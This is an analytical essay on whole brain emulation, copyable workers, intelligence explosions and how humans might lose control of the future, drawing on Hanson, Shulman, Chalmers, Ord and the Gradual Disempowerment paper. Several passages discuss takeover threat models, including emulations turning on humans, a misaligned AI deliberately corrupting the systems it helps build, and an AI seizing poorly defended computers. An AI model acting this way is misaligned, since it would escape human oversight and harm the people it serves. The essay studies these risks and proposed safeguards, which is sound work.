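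Deletion raises the question of whether a copy dies or only forgets an afternoon. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly more than a third thought the person would survive, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. But the machine preserves all of the person's memories, while deleting one of the plumber's copies loses the memory of its last two hours. Someone could therefore believe they would survive the machine and still object to being the copy.

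The law would also have to decide whether an agreement made before copying binds the copy. The plumber agrees in the morning that 999 copies will end after the job, and each copy remembers agreeing. If one changes its mind when the job is done, holding it to the agreement looks much like killing it. If it is allowed to live, its owner or the public must pay for its hardware. Employers would prefer people who never change their minds, which would reduce disputes but not settle what the law should be.

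Anyone who stole an emulated person's file could secretly run a million copies, put them to work and torture them. Karnofsky therefore thinks that a world of emulated people would need enforceable human rights from the start (*Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, 2021). Whoever controls the computer controls everything its inhabitants see and feel, so a dictator could program a virtual city to reset itself whenever somebody was about to take power. The regime might last as long as the machines kept running.

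But the same control could make it physically impossible for one inhabitant to hit another, and could free them all from hunger and disease. Karnofsky also expects much better social science. A person could find out whether meditation helps by making a copy that meditates for several years at high speed, then asking it. Digital people arguably matter more than most other technologies because they would change how people govern and understand themselves, as well as how much they produce. By the test of who controls the future, this could be an upheaval even if economic growth stayed modest and no mind became smarter than a person.

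### Whether a ban would work

Hanson has argued since 1994 that laws against emulation or copying would only delay the change, because some country would allow it and the profits would create a black market where it was illegal. He thinks only global and "draconian" enforcement could keep wages from falling. He also thinks delay would make things worse, because computers would keep getting cheaper and the first few dozen people scanned could then fill almost every job before anyone else had a chance.

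How easily governments could enforce limits on emulations would depend largely on what an emulation costs to run. With present hardware, each would need about 20,000 chips, which are hard to hide. If the cost fell to $2 an hour, an emulation might need only one chip, and a ban on copying would be almost as hard to enforce as a ban on copying films. Creating the first emulation would still be a conspicuous project costing billions of dollars, so governments that wanted to stop the technology would have their best chance before anybody had a working file. After that, they could still reserve many jobs for humans by requiring licences, because an emulation kept secret couldn't work openly in a licensed profession such as medicine.

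Delay could also give governments time to provide everyone with a share in the assets that are going to grow, a benefit that Hanson's argument leaves out. A few thousand dollars per person could make the difference between comfort and destitution, so even a short delay might help if governments used it well.

### Whether anyone would agree to a scan

Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so volunteering would be a large sacrifice for someone at the peak of a career. But a thousand volunteers would be only about one person in eight million, and some might be terminally ill. In 1994 Hanson thought that many of the first people scanned would be cryonics patients, who are frozen after death in the hope of being revived. If the first working emulation combines data from many donated brains, as Schons expects, no living person would have to volunteer.

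A shortage of volunteers would therefore do little to protect wages. It would mostly affect who was copied. Few of the best lawyers would probably be willing to die to be scanned, so the first copies might be competent rather than excellent, but plenty of clients would still hire them at $2 an hour.

### Whether humans would keep their property

Humans in this economy would be rich and slow, while emulations would do all the work and vastly outnumber them. In the 2012 talk, Hanson compares humans to today's retirees. Workers could kill retirees and take their savings, but they don't, partly because this would threaten the institutions that protect everyone else's savings. He thinks emulations are less likely to revolt if they share laws and banks with humans, and more likely to revolt if humans treat them as property or banish them to separate places.

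Caplan, in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, finds this much too hopeful. If emulations think like humans, they will develop a separate identity within a few of their own generations, which will pass very quickly. Suppose each 30-year generation has a 1% chance of violent conflict. At a thousand times human speed, a generation lasts 11 days, so the chance of at least one conflict is about 28% in a calendar year and over 96% in ten.

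The calculation treats the risk in each generation as independent, which probably exaggerates the danger, because institutions that have survived for a thousand years may be sturdier than new ones. But Hanson doesn't think the risk is negligible. After a debate with Caplan, who reported that Hanson saw a 30% chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year, Hanson clarified in a comment on Econlib (2016) that he had meant at most 30%.

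The comparison with retirees is also weaker than it looks. Retired people can vote, many workers are their children, and nearly every worker expects to retire. Emulations would share some of these ties at first, because they would remember human families and might want a secure retirement. After a thousand subjective years, those ties would be much weaker. Emulations could also take most human wealth without violence, by voting for high taxes on people who don't work.

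Caplan expects owners to copy only docile, "robot-like" people, which he thinks would largely remove the danger and leave humans in charge of business and politics. Hanson agrees that docile minds might be the most productive, but the market would select for productivity, and nobody knows whether the most productive minds would defer to humans.

### If cheaper AI takes the work first

*The Age of Em* assumes that when emulations arrive, AI research will be less than halfway to human-level ability. Hanson based this partly on informal conversations with AI researchers, who typically said their own field had covered 5% to 10% of the distance in twenty years. Alexander objected in 2016 that Hanson had set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers while accepting a few enthusiasts' word on brain scanning. He added that engineers rarely copy biology. They built cars with engines instead of artificial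 muscles, and the first aeroplanes didn't flap their wings.

Progress since then has favoured Alexander's view. AI already writes most of the code at a leading AI company, while nobody has emulated a worm that can learn. The wage argument still applies, but to AI rather than emulations. If AI can do an hour's legal work for ten cents, competition pushes the fee towards ten cents, and AI undercuts an emulated lawyer who costs $2 to run just as it undercuts a human one. Emulations could earn a living only from the jobs AI left over. There might be far fewer emulated workers than Hanson imagined, and humans would already depend on property or transfers when the first one arrived.

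Human owners would then also lose one protection. Hanson hopes that emulations would respect human property, partly because they would be people who remember human life and have savings of their own to protect. An AI system might have neither such memories nor savings, so whether it respected property would depend on how its makers had trained it and who controlled it.

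## Testing whether emulation would set off an intelligence explosion anyway

In Hanson's scenario, a typical emulated worker thinks a thousand times as fast as a human, so each does a thousand years of work in a calendar year. Some of these workers would design chips, improve emulation software or do AI research, yet the scenario includes no mind far smarter than a person. If such minds would inevitably follow, emulation would transform the world partly by starting the intelligence explosion that Hanson considers unnecessary.

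It could start one in three ways:

1. Copied and speeded-up researchers build better hardware and smarter AI.
2. Engineers edit emulated minds until they are smarter than any human.
3. The neuroscience behind emulation gives AI companies the design for a brain-inspired AI, perhaps before anyone has finished an emulation.

### Emulation as the first step in Chalmers's argument

Chalmers argues for superintelligence in three steps: machines will match human intelligence, then exceed it, then far exceed it. He supports the first step by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that a good emulation would behave as intelligently as the original.

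Chalmers doesn't think emulation by itself would lead to greater intelligence. He calls a way of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulation probably isn't either, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is just more like the original person. Machine learning is extendible, because a better learning algorithm can produce a more intelligent system. But Chalmers thinks emulations would help people find an extendible method, through faster hardware, large teams of copies, modified brains or a better understanding of how thinking works.

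The last step depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that smarter systems are proportionately better at designing smart systems. In his example, the thesis would fail if a 10% gain in intelligence led to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21% above where it started.

Chalmers allows decades for each of the last two steps, while Hanson expects the whole emulation era to last a year or two. Both could be right in calendar time. Researchers who think a thousand times as fast as humans would also get through 20 years of thinking in about a week, so decades of research could fit easily into Hanson's era if the work required little besides thought.

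### What Hanson and Shulman disagreed about in 2008

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects an online argument from late 2008 about whether an AI could improve itself extremely fast, or "go foom". Several of the posts, including some by Shulman and the economist James Miller, are about emulation.

In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson imagines dozens of groups attempting an emulation once a project with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Most fail within a decade. When one succeeds, investors rush to fund its rivals, and Hanson doubts the leader could stay much more than a year ahead. The leader then tries to make its emulation cheaper by taking shortcuts in the software while checking that the emulated person stays sane. Hanson expects costs to fall easily at first, by several factors of ten, before further savings become hard to find.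 Emulated workers then speed up the world economy, which settles into a faster rate of growth.

Hanson grants that emulations would improve both emulation software and chips, and that growth might jump again within a few years. But he expects researchers in any new field to use up the easy discoveries first, and his own years in AI research convinced him that redesigning minds would be very hard. He adds that the emulations' society might be rich enough to manage it anyway.

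Shulman replied the same day with "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". He accepts that easy gains would come before hard ones, but focuses on the point when running an emulated engineer becomes cheaper than hiring a human one. A project that had been making good progress with a few thousand people could then copy its best engineers as many times as its hardware allowed. A government could give it a large share of the country's data centres, enough for millions of copies. Shulman thinks so many researchers would make large gains even if the easy ones were gone.

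He puts this into an equation:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here s is the researcher-years spent improving emulations so far, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. Research raises s, which raises e, which speeds up research. Shulman concludes that improvement may fizzle if h is small but explodes if h is large.

The equation doesn't quite support this. Multiplying h by a hundred makes everything happen a hundred times as fast, but the relation between e and s stays the same, so diminishing returns don't become increasing ones. If improvements run out on a small computer, they run out at the same point on a large one, only sooner. Hardware still affects whether emulated researchers matter at all, because human researchers do most of the work when h is small. The speed also matters to everybody else, because ten years of improvement could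 take ten years or five weeks.

The equation also assumes that a million researchers achieve a thousand times as much as a thousand researchers. Any duplicated work would make extra hardware less useful than Shulman suggests.

Hanson replied that being good at making emulations doesn't make a company good at making cheaper ones. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $40 an hour to run and customers would pay $200. Using the engineer for in-house research then costs the company $200 an hour in lost income, so it gets no discount. Yudkowsky answered that the company would get its researchers at cost while rivals paid the market price. Shulman pointed out that selling emulations could leak the technology, which gives the company a reason to keep them to itself.

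This part of the argument is about who would get ahead. If every laboratory could rent emulated engineers, research would speed up everywhere, and an explosion would be just as likely as if one company kept them all. The likelihood of an explosion depends on how long the gains last, and Hanson and Shulman offered judgements about that without measurements to settle the question.

Hanson also told his critics that his scenario assumed emulation without any other form of machine intelligence. The scenario therefore can't show that emulations would fail to build one. Shulman asked him to imagine researchers who study for a hundred years in eight hours, then split into a million copies running at a thousand times human speed. In a month, the copies would have about 83 million years of working time between them. Shulman asked whether they would really be unable to write a superhuman AI in that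 time.

Shulman's challenge is hard to answer if emulations run that fast. But the hardware in the earlier cost estimate reaches only about five times human speed, so a hundred years of study would take twenty. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's scenario as written was "just more of the same but faster", not a singularity in either Vinge's sense or Good's.

### Making emulated minds smarter

Yudkowsky also argued that anyone able to make an emulation a thousand times cheaper without driving it insane would know enough to upgrade it. Hanson answered that the first emulations would probably be far more detailed than necessary, so engineers could cut costs a lot by leaving detail out.

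The earlier cost estimate supports Hanson on the first savings, because its tenfold cut, from $400,000 an hour to $40,000, doesn't require understanding how the person thinks. Cutting the cost another hundredfold might well require that understanding.

Engineers could also try to raise intelligence without understanding it. They could copy one emulated person a thousand times, alter each copy slightly, test them all, and repeat the process with the best one. If each test took 40 hours, one round would cost $1.6 billion at today's $40,000 an hour, but only $800,000 at the $20 an hour that emulation might cost by 2048. A company could afford hundreds of rounds at the lower price.

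A 40-hour test might pick out people who solve puzzles faster, but it wouldn't show whether they stay sane or keep their values over ten years. Most random changes to a brain would also harm it, so nearly all the altered copies would be damaged people.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on whether emulation could make AI safer, gives two more reasons for doubt. Even drugs can alter someone's personality, and making a person much smarter would be a far bigger change. AI systems would also be easier to improve than emulated brains, so a company that wanted smarter machines would work on AI unless something stopped it.

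The second reason is stronger. Editing emulations would be an important route to an explosion mainly if emulation came well before human-level AI, or if governments had banned further AI development but not emulation.

### Which technology comes last

According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that the amount of warning people get depends on the order in which scanning, neuron models and powerful enough computers arrive.

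Miller's post in the Hanson and Yudkowsky volume describes what happens if computing power is the last requirement for emulation to be met. A group with $300 million rents about $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours. Its emulation thinks at perhaps a tenth of human speed. This is useless as labour, but everybody can now see that cheap emulations are coming, and they have years to prepare. Miller feared that governments would use the time to race each other and would neglect safety.

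If models of neurons are the last part of emulation to be developed, computers may already be cheap when the first emulation works. Suppose the world has AI chips equivalent to 100 million H100s at the end of 2027, then keeps spending the same amount on chips while the price of computing power halves every two years. Twenty years later it would have about a thousand times as much computing power, enough for five million emulations at 20,000 H100-equivalents each. A company with a working model could start copying people as soon as it could rent or buy enough existing hardware.

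A late breakthrough in scanning would be nearly as sudden, and the first few people scanned might then supply all the copies, as Hanson warned.

Most technologies improve gradually because people have to invent each version. A commenter in the reading group explains why emulation could be an exception, since its makers copy a design that evolution has already finished. The comment compares this to picking the lock on another civilisation's store of nanotechnology, where better lockpicks give you nothing until the lock opens, and then you have everything inside.

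Models of neurons currently look likely to come last, since nobody can emulate how even a worm learns. This makes a sudden arrival more likely than Miller's slow one. But the lock comparison exaggerates the surprise, because researchers would almost certainly emulate a fly and a mouse before a person. In Schons's optimistic timeline, about a decade separates a convincing mouse emulation from a human one, and a mouse that learned and remembered inside a computer would be hard to overlook.

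### Adding 90,000 emulated researchers

Suppose 10,000 people are doing AI research, and a company adds 90,000 emulated researchers who are equally good. Research labour rises tenfold. If each doubling of labour raises the pace of progress by a factor of only about 1.4, progress becomes √10, or about 3.2, times as fast.

At 20,000 chips each, the 90,000 emulations need 1.8 billion chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* puts the world's stock at 100 million H100-equivalents in December 2027, an eighteenth of what the emulations need. The forecast seems about right so far. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports just over 15 million in January 2026, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. Two more years of tripling would bring it to about 135 million.

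At $2 an hour per chip, the 90,000 emulations would cost about $32 trillion a year, roughly the size of the US economy. At $20 an hour per emulation, they would cost $16 billion a year, which a large AI company could pay.

The next table assumes that every emulation runs at human speed and works on AI research, and that the number of human researchers stays at 10,000. The 2047 figures also assume constant spending and halving prices.

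| Chips used for emulation | Emulated researchers | Research labour | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the 2027 stock | 50 | 1.005 times | 1.002 times |
| All of the 2027 stock | 5,000 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 1% of the 2047 stock | 51,000 | 6 times | 2.5 times |
| All of the 2047 stock | 5.1 million | 510 times | 23 times |

Running the emulations at five times human speed helps, but not enough to change the result for 2027. If all the chips in the world ran emulations at that speed, the emulations would do the work of 25,000 researchers and make progress 1.9 times as fast. But no chips would be left for experiments, and AI research would nearly stop without experiments, so emulations that need this much computing power could not start an intelligence explosion.

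Cheap emulations might set off an intelligence explosion. A pace 2.5 or even 23 times as fast isn't an explosion in itself, and whether it became one would depend on the exponent in the growth equation, which nobody knows.

Cotra estimates that AI had already increased Anthropic's research labour roughly tenfold by autumn 2026. A company that wants another tenfold increase can get it from more and better AI systems, decades before emulations are likely to be cheap.

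### Whether emulation research brings dangerous AI nearer

Emulation research could contribute to an intelligence explosion even if nobody completes an emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that no project can go straight from nothing to a whole human mind. It would first produce partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how a neuron learns, which AI companies could use immediately. The author accepts that a complete emulation could be very valuable, because it would start out with human values. But a project that stopped halfway would have made AI more capable without producing a mind that has those values.

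A commenter on the post replies that this depends on the kind of research. The commenter thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which thousands of small studies are already investigating. A map of a whole brain's wiring would add little to that work. It would reveal more about the few thousand groups of neurons behind drives such as loneliness and compassion, which could help people who want to give AI good motives. The commenter also doubts that anyone could build a useful AI by copying a brain without understanding it. Even the fastest computers can't run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating every transistor in the original machine.

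This argument works well for brain mapping but less well for emulation. An emulated worker has to learn on the job, so an emulation project must eventually work out the brain's learning rules, which are what an AI company would most want.

The other reply is that the effect is tiny. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* roughly estimates, with the help of an AI model, how $100 million spent on emulation research would affect AI timelines. It multiplies neuroscience's share of the credit for AI progress, estimated at 3%, by the size of the investment relative to a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience, about 7%. The result is 0.21% of a year, or less than a day. The high estimate is about four days.

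The 3% comes partly from a list of twenty major advances in deep learning. Neuroscience strongly influenced only two, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used to recognise images. It had at most a weak influence on five others, and none on the remaining thirteen, which include the transformer design behind today's language models.

The estimate is convincing for a modest grant made now. It is less convincing for a project that comes close to succeeding, since neuroscience may have contributed so little to AI because it hasn't yet found the brain's learning rules. The memo's high estimate allows for a breakthrough by assuming a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves AI five years, an average of one year saved per decade. Someone who thinks an emulation project would make such a discovery much more likely should expect a larger effect.

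If the AI Futures Project is right that a company could replace all its human AI researchers in 2027, emulation research has almost no time left to bring that date forward. Emulation research would matter more if today's methods stalled for decades, because a learning algorithm taken from the brain might then restart progress in AI.

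## Deciding which risks depend on how fast the change comes

Copied workers could transform growth and wages without an intelligence explosion. An explosion matters most for the fourth test, control of the future, because a company or machine that got far ahead of everyone else within months might be impossible to stop. If the lead took decades to build, other people could see it coming.

### Whether ordinary growth gets there anyway

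Hanson thought the prediction in Chalmers's 2010 paper of superintelligence within centuries was too weak to be interesting, because ordinary growth would get there anyway. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and culture and the economy have added much more to what people can do together. He thinks humanity's collective ability has grown by as much in the last 100,000 years as the gap between a mouse and a human.

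Hanson also thought that the conflicts Chalmers feared between people and smarter machines arise between any two generations. The old want to keep their power and have the young respect their values. He suggested handling this with familiar legal contracts, in which an older generation pays a younger one to preserve certain loyalties.

Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored timing. At three points a decade, IQ scores would rise by 90 points in 300 years. The average person would then match someone who scores 190 today. That is extraordinary for a human, but the gain is far smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse. Culture and economic growth might do more, but by Hanson's own account they took 100,000 years to produce a gap that large. Chalmers saw no argument that they would now do so in a few centuries.

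Hanson does have an argument for a speed-up, in his forecasts of a new growth era, but it extrapolates from two past jumps and is about economic output, not intelligence.

Chalmers saw two problems with contracts between humans and machines. Humans might have too little to offer to make keeping the deal worthwhile for the machines, and the machines might have little reason to respect human law. Both problems depend on what the machines value. Even fairly similar values might not be enough to protect humans, just as they didn't protect indigenous peoples from invading societies.

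Hanson, in *When Is “Soon”?*, answered that such a vast difference in power makes sense only if a single machine suddenly gets far ahead of everything else. If the whole of civilisation speeds up instead, so that the next 300 years bring as much change as the last 100,000, each generation would still live alongside a next one that was only somewhat more capable. He thinks this small gap, much more than shared values, kept past conflicts between generations manageable. He also thinks the speed of one process relative to another is what matters. For example, a patient might not mind a cancer progressing ten times faster than expected if the search for a cure went a hundred times faster.

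Such fast change would be a problem for biological people because they would not speed up. If 100,000 years of change happened in 300 years, history would run about 333 times as fast, and a 30-year generation would last about 33 days. A biological person who lived to 80 would overlap with nearly 900 generations of faster minds.

Hanson anticipates this with a thought experiment in which the economy had kept doubling only every thousand years, and a few people from each generation had their brains preserved in plastic and were revived over the next thousand generations. He doubts that they would make conflict unmanageable. He seems right, but the revived people would be few and weak, and would live on whatever terms their hosts offered. They might be safe and still have no say over the future, which is what the fourth test is about.

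In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, an article by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, Hanson accepts part of Chalmers's point. He writes that if change speeds up while lifespans stay the same or get longer, overlapping generations will differ more in power and values, and will have more to fight about. He denies only that this has much to do with AI. One objection, in a reply posted with the comment, is that we could call a computer virus our "descendant" too, without learning anything about how to treat it. The comparison with generations fits emulations better, because an emulated person starts out with human values, while an AI's makers have to give it those values.

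Chalmers is right that timing matters and that contracts may fail. Hanson is also right that we can learn little about the danger from a date such as "within centuries", because the danger depends on how fast machines gain power compared with the people and other machines that might restrain them.

Speed alone could also create the gap in power. Chalmers describes a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. A few hundred emulated physicists, no smarter than the originals, could do this if they ran about 160 million times as fast as a human brain and never had to wait for an experiment. No known hardware comes close to that speed, but Chalmers's worry applies to extremely fast copies as well as to smarter minds.

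### What a faster pace changes

If AI capability grew 50% a year, or made the same progress ten times as fast, its growth would be exponential in both cases, not super-exponential.

| | 50% a year | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement while a parliament spends two years on a law | 2.3-fold | 3,300-fold |
| Difference between one yearly release and the next | 1.5-fold | 58-fold |
| Advantage over a rival six months behind | 1.2-fold | 7.6-fold |

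Ord warns about all three effects. AI research might speed up while safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's response stayed slow. Larger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A bigger gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

A company could make the jumps smaller by releasing a new system every five weeks instead of every year. But some faults take months of use to show up, so people might learn little about one system before the next replaces it.

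The advantage in the last row depends on the answer to Hanson's question about relative speed. If the rival's research speeds up only when the rival reaches the leader's present level, the rival stays six months behind and the leader's advantage grows to 7.6-fold. If both speed up at the same time, for instance because both can buy the same AI researchers, the leader's advantage stays at 1.2-fold and its lead shrinks to 18 days.

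Ord also fears that a single misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from what its makers intended) could deliberately corrupt all the systems it helps to build. This could happen at any speed, but if change is fast, the AI could corrupt many successors before anyone noticed.

### Whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world

In the 2008 debate, Hanson illustrated the idea of a sudden takeover with an imaginary company called UberTool. It develops tools for improving its own tools and keeps the best ones to itself, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

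Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Six years later, his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents like those later used on the web. The team was far ahead of everybody else, but its tools did not make its members radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

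Yudkowsky argued that a project pulls ahead when its output quickly improves the project itself. He thought this was why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not, since the team got better software each year but kept the same brains.

AI research in 2026 looks more like Yudkowsky's case than Engelbart's. If Cotra's estimate is right, AI had raised research labour at Anthropic about tenfold by the autumn, which Engelbart's tools never did for his team. But OpenAI's research agents also improved quickly during the year, so the leading company was not the only one to benefit.

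Hanson listed factors that affect how far a leader gets ahead. Leads grow if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink if competitors can copy one another, need one another's products or own shares in one another. He pointed out that our form of life seems to have wiped out all others on Earth, while the first farmers and industrialists gained much smaller advantages, mainly because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky added that an AI might take over badly defended computers and then defend them against other AIs.

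Automation could stop many of the leaks. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* points out that if AI systems did all the secret work, no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. This is a good reason not to rely on the history of farming and industry, where knowledge spread through people.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, Davidson (2025) considers whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of world output. That country might then dominate the world without attacking anyone, though he stresses on Forethought's site that the idea is speculative.

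A simple calculation shows when this could happen. Suppose the leading country starts with a quarter of world output and doubles its output every year. The other countries don't grow for two years, then copy its methods and grow equally fast. After two years the leader has 57% of world output, and it keeps that share.

Now suppose growth is super-exponential, so that the leader's output doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, three times in the third and so on. The others again follow the same path two years behind. After five years the leader has doubled its output 15 times and the others only six times, which gives the leader over 99% of world output.

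In the simple model, copied workers produce steady exponential growth, so they would give the leading country a large but limited advantage. That country would need a growth rate that keeps rising to leave everybody else behind. Either an intelligence explosion or a large enough population of copied researchers could produce one.

Both calculations assume the leader needs nothing from abroad. In practice it would need chips, machinery and minerals, and its suppliers could raise their prices or refuse to sell. The commenter accepts that a physical attack or a very strong trade embargo could stop the leader. A country with under 1% of world output might still have nuclear weapons, so economic dominance alone wouldn't necessarily pass the fourth test.

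### Losing control slowly

People could also lose control without any company or country getting ahead. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the economy, governments and culture serve people fairly well largely because they need people. AI could remove this need through many small improvements, without a sudden jump or a plot by machines.

About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output, so firms mostly employ people to make what other people want. If machines do the work, workers receive less money and have less influence over what firms make. In the milder outcome, people stay rich while a growing share of the economy serves AI systems. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

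Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them, and the same might be true of a state funded by taxes on AI companies. Human police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what a ruler can order, but automated forces might remove that limit.

Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers usually died out when their communities failed, but one that AI systems created and passed on among themselves could survive without human followers.

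Trying to fix one of these problems can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people can still buy what they need. But they then rely on the government for that income, and it no longer depends on their taxes as it used to.

Emulations would change only part of this. An emulated soldier could refuse an order, and emulated taxpayers could demand the vote. But the state still wouldn't need biological humans, and a ruler might copy only the most obedient soldiers.

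Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also notice what is happening and organise against it. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI in 2023. Countries also differ, so a uniform worldwide decline seems unlikely. The European Union might cushion job losses better than the United States, and China's ruling party could control AI more tightly.

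This is a convincing criticism of the smooth path that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it is less reassuring about where that path ends. Jedlička grants that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived, and a strike works only while employers need the strikers. So resistance would have to win lasting rights before machines could replace most workers.

Jedlička also thinks the expectation of a technological singularity could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a rumour can make a healthy bank fail if enough customers believe it. Society could then change abruptly without an intelligence explosion or a working brain emulation.

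*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a different criticism, guessing that these scenarios are about ten times less likely than a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. It also questions whether handing decisions to aligned AI would be bad, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. It adds that people might be able to deal with gradual problems as they emerge, which might not be possible with an AI takeover or a coup.

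The figure of ten is only a guess, but slow change does give people years to notice a problem and try several remedies. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, however, people lose their bargaining power during those same years, so waiting until the harm is obvious could be a serious mistake.

Personal AI assistants might help by representing each person's interests. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors doubts that this would be enough, even if every assistant were fully aligned with its owner. The co-author imagines an arms race between neighbouring communities that all have superb AI diplomats. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might invent cleverer ways of committing themselves to threats. The co-author isn't sure whether cooperation problems get easier or harder when everybody becomes smarter.

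### The four tests at three speeds

The next table compares an intelligence explosion with two alternatives. In one, machines can do nearly all human work and their owners can copy them cheaply, but their intelligence doesn't grow explosively. In the other, AI takes over jobs one by one over several decades.

| Test | Intelligence explosion | Copyable workers without one | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|
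| Output grows 30% a year | Likely if machines can also do physical work | Possible once machine workers are cheap, unless essential tasks still need people | No |
| Most people can't live on their wages | Likely, perhaps within a few years | Likely once machines cost less than people | Possible after decades |
| Science goes ten times as fast | Likely where thinking is the main limit, less so where experiments are | Possible, but might take a hundred times as many researchers | No |
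| Others can't reverse the decisions of those in control | Possible within months, perhaps by one project | Possible within years, by whoever owns the most machines or by the copies themselves | Possible after decades, without anyone planning it |

Control of the future is at risk in all three columns. An intelligence explosion mainly changes how much warning people get and how likely a single project is to end up in charge. It matters much less for wages.

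### Preparing without knowing the speed

Broad ownership of companies, land and machines would help in all three cases, provided people received their share before wages fell. They would need the largest share in the slow case, because assets that grow slowly bring in less to live on. Kulveit and colleagues worry about people depending on the state, which is a reason to give them assets instead of payments that a government could stop. Ownership alone may not preserve power, though. England's landed aristocracy started the Industrial Revolution rich and still lost influence to the new entrepreneurs, so people would need shares in new industries as well as old ones.

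Governments could also decide early who may copy a mind, whether copies can vote, and whether a police force may consist of a million copies of one obedient officer. Many of these rules would apply to AI systems as well as emulations. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the rights of digital beings among the questions that need norms and laws, and warns that an intelligence explosion would leave no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. If progress were slow, writing the rules too early would do little harm.

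Slower deployment would keep people in jobs such as policing and judging, where their ability to refuse matters most. It would help least in an intelligence explosion, because a company can use AI to build better AI without selling any of it to the public. Even then, a runaway system could do less damage if people still ran the weapons and power grids. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, since companies and countries that adopt them may be outcompeted by those that don't.

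Limits on self-improvement are justified mainly if an explosion is likely. Ord mentions monthly speed limits on capability, compulsory pauses when systems reach certain levels, and bans on some ways of automating AI research. A limit of 10% a month would still let capability triple every year, but it would prevent the 58-fold yearly rise in the earlier example. If self-improvement were going to slow down on its own, the limit would rarely apply, and pauses or bans would delay useful work for little gain in safety. But a steady tenfold speed-up would also be dangerous, so governments shouldn't wait for proof of an explosion.

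Hanson objects to strict controls because he is wary of the power needed to stop every team in the world from building minds with unapproved values. He compares people who would hold back progress until they could fix the values of future minds to political totalitarians. In the symposium on Chalmers's paper, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a system smarter than people that would stop anyone from building smarter ones until the risks were better understood. Chalmers thought a Nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of equal intelligence, so a more intelligent ordinary AI would probably exist by the time it was ready. If the Nanny did work, it might make decisions that nobody else could reverse. A limit that applied only to the few companies with the largest data centres would require much less power to enforce.

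Requiring companies to report their generation times would be even less of a burden. The reports would be of little use if self-improvement never took off, but they would take so little effort that even a small chance of an explosion could justify them. Ord would have companies report the time for a model's initial training separately from the time for later training on tasks with checkable answers. If the total fell from twelve months to six and then to three, regulators would have a reason to impose a speed limit. If it stayed at six months, singular growth would be impossible, but each new system could still be far more capable than the last.
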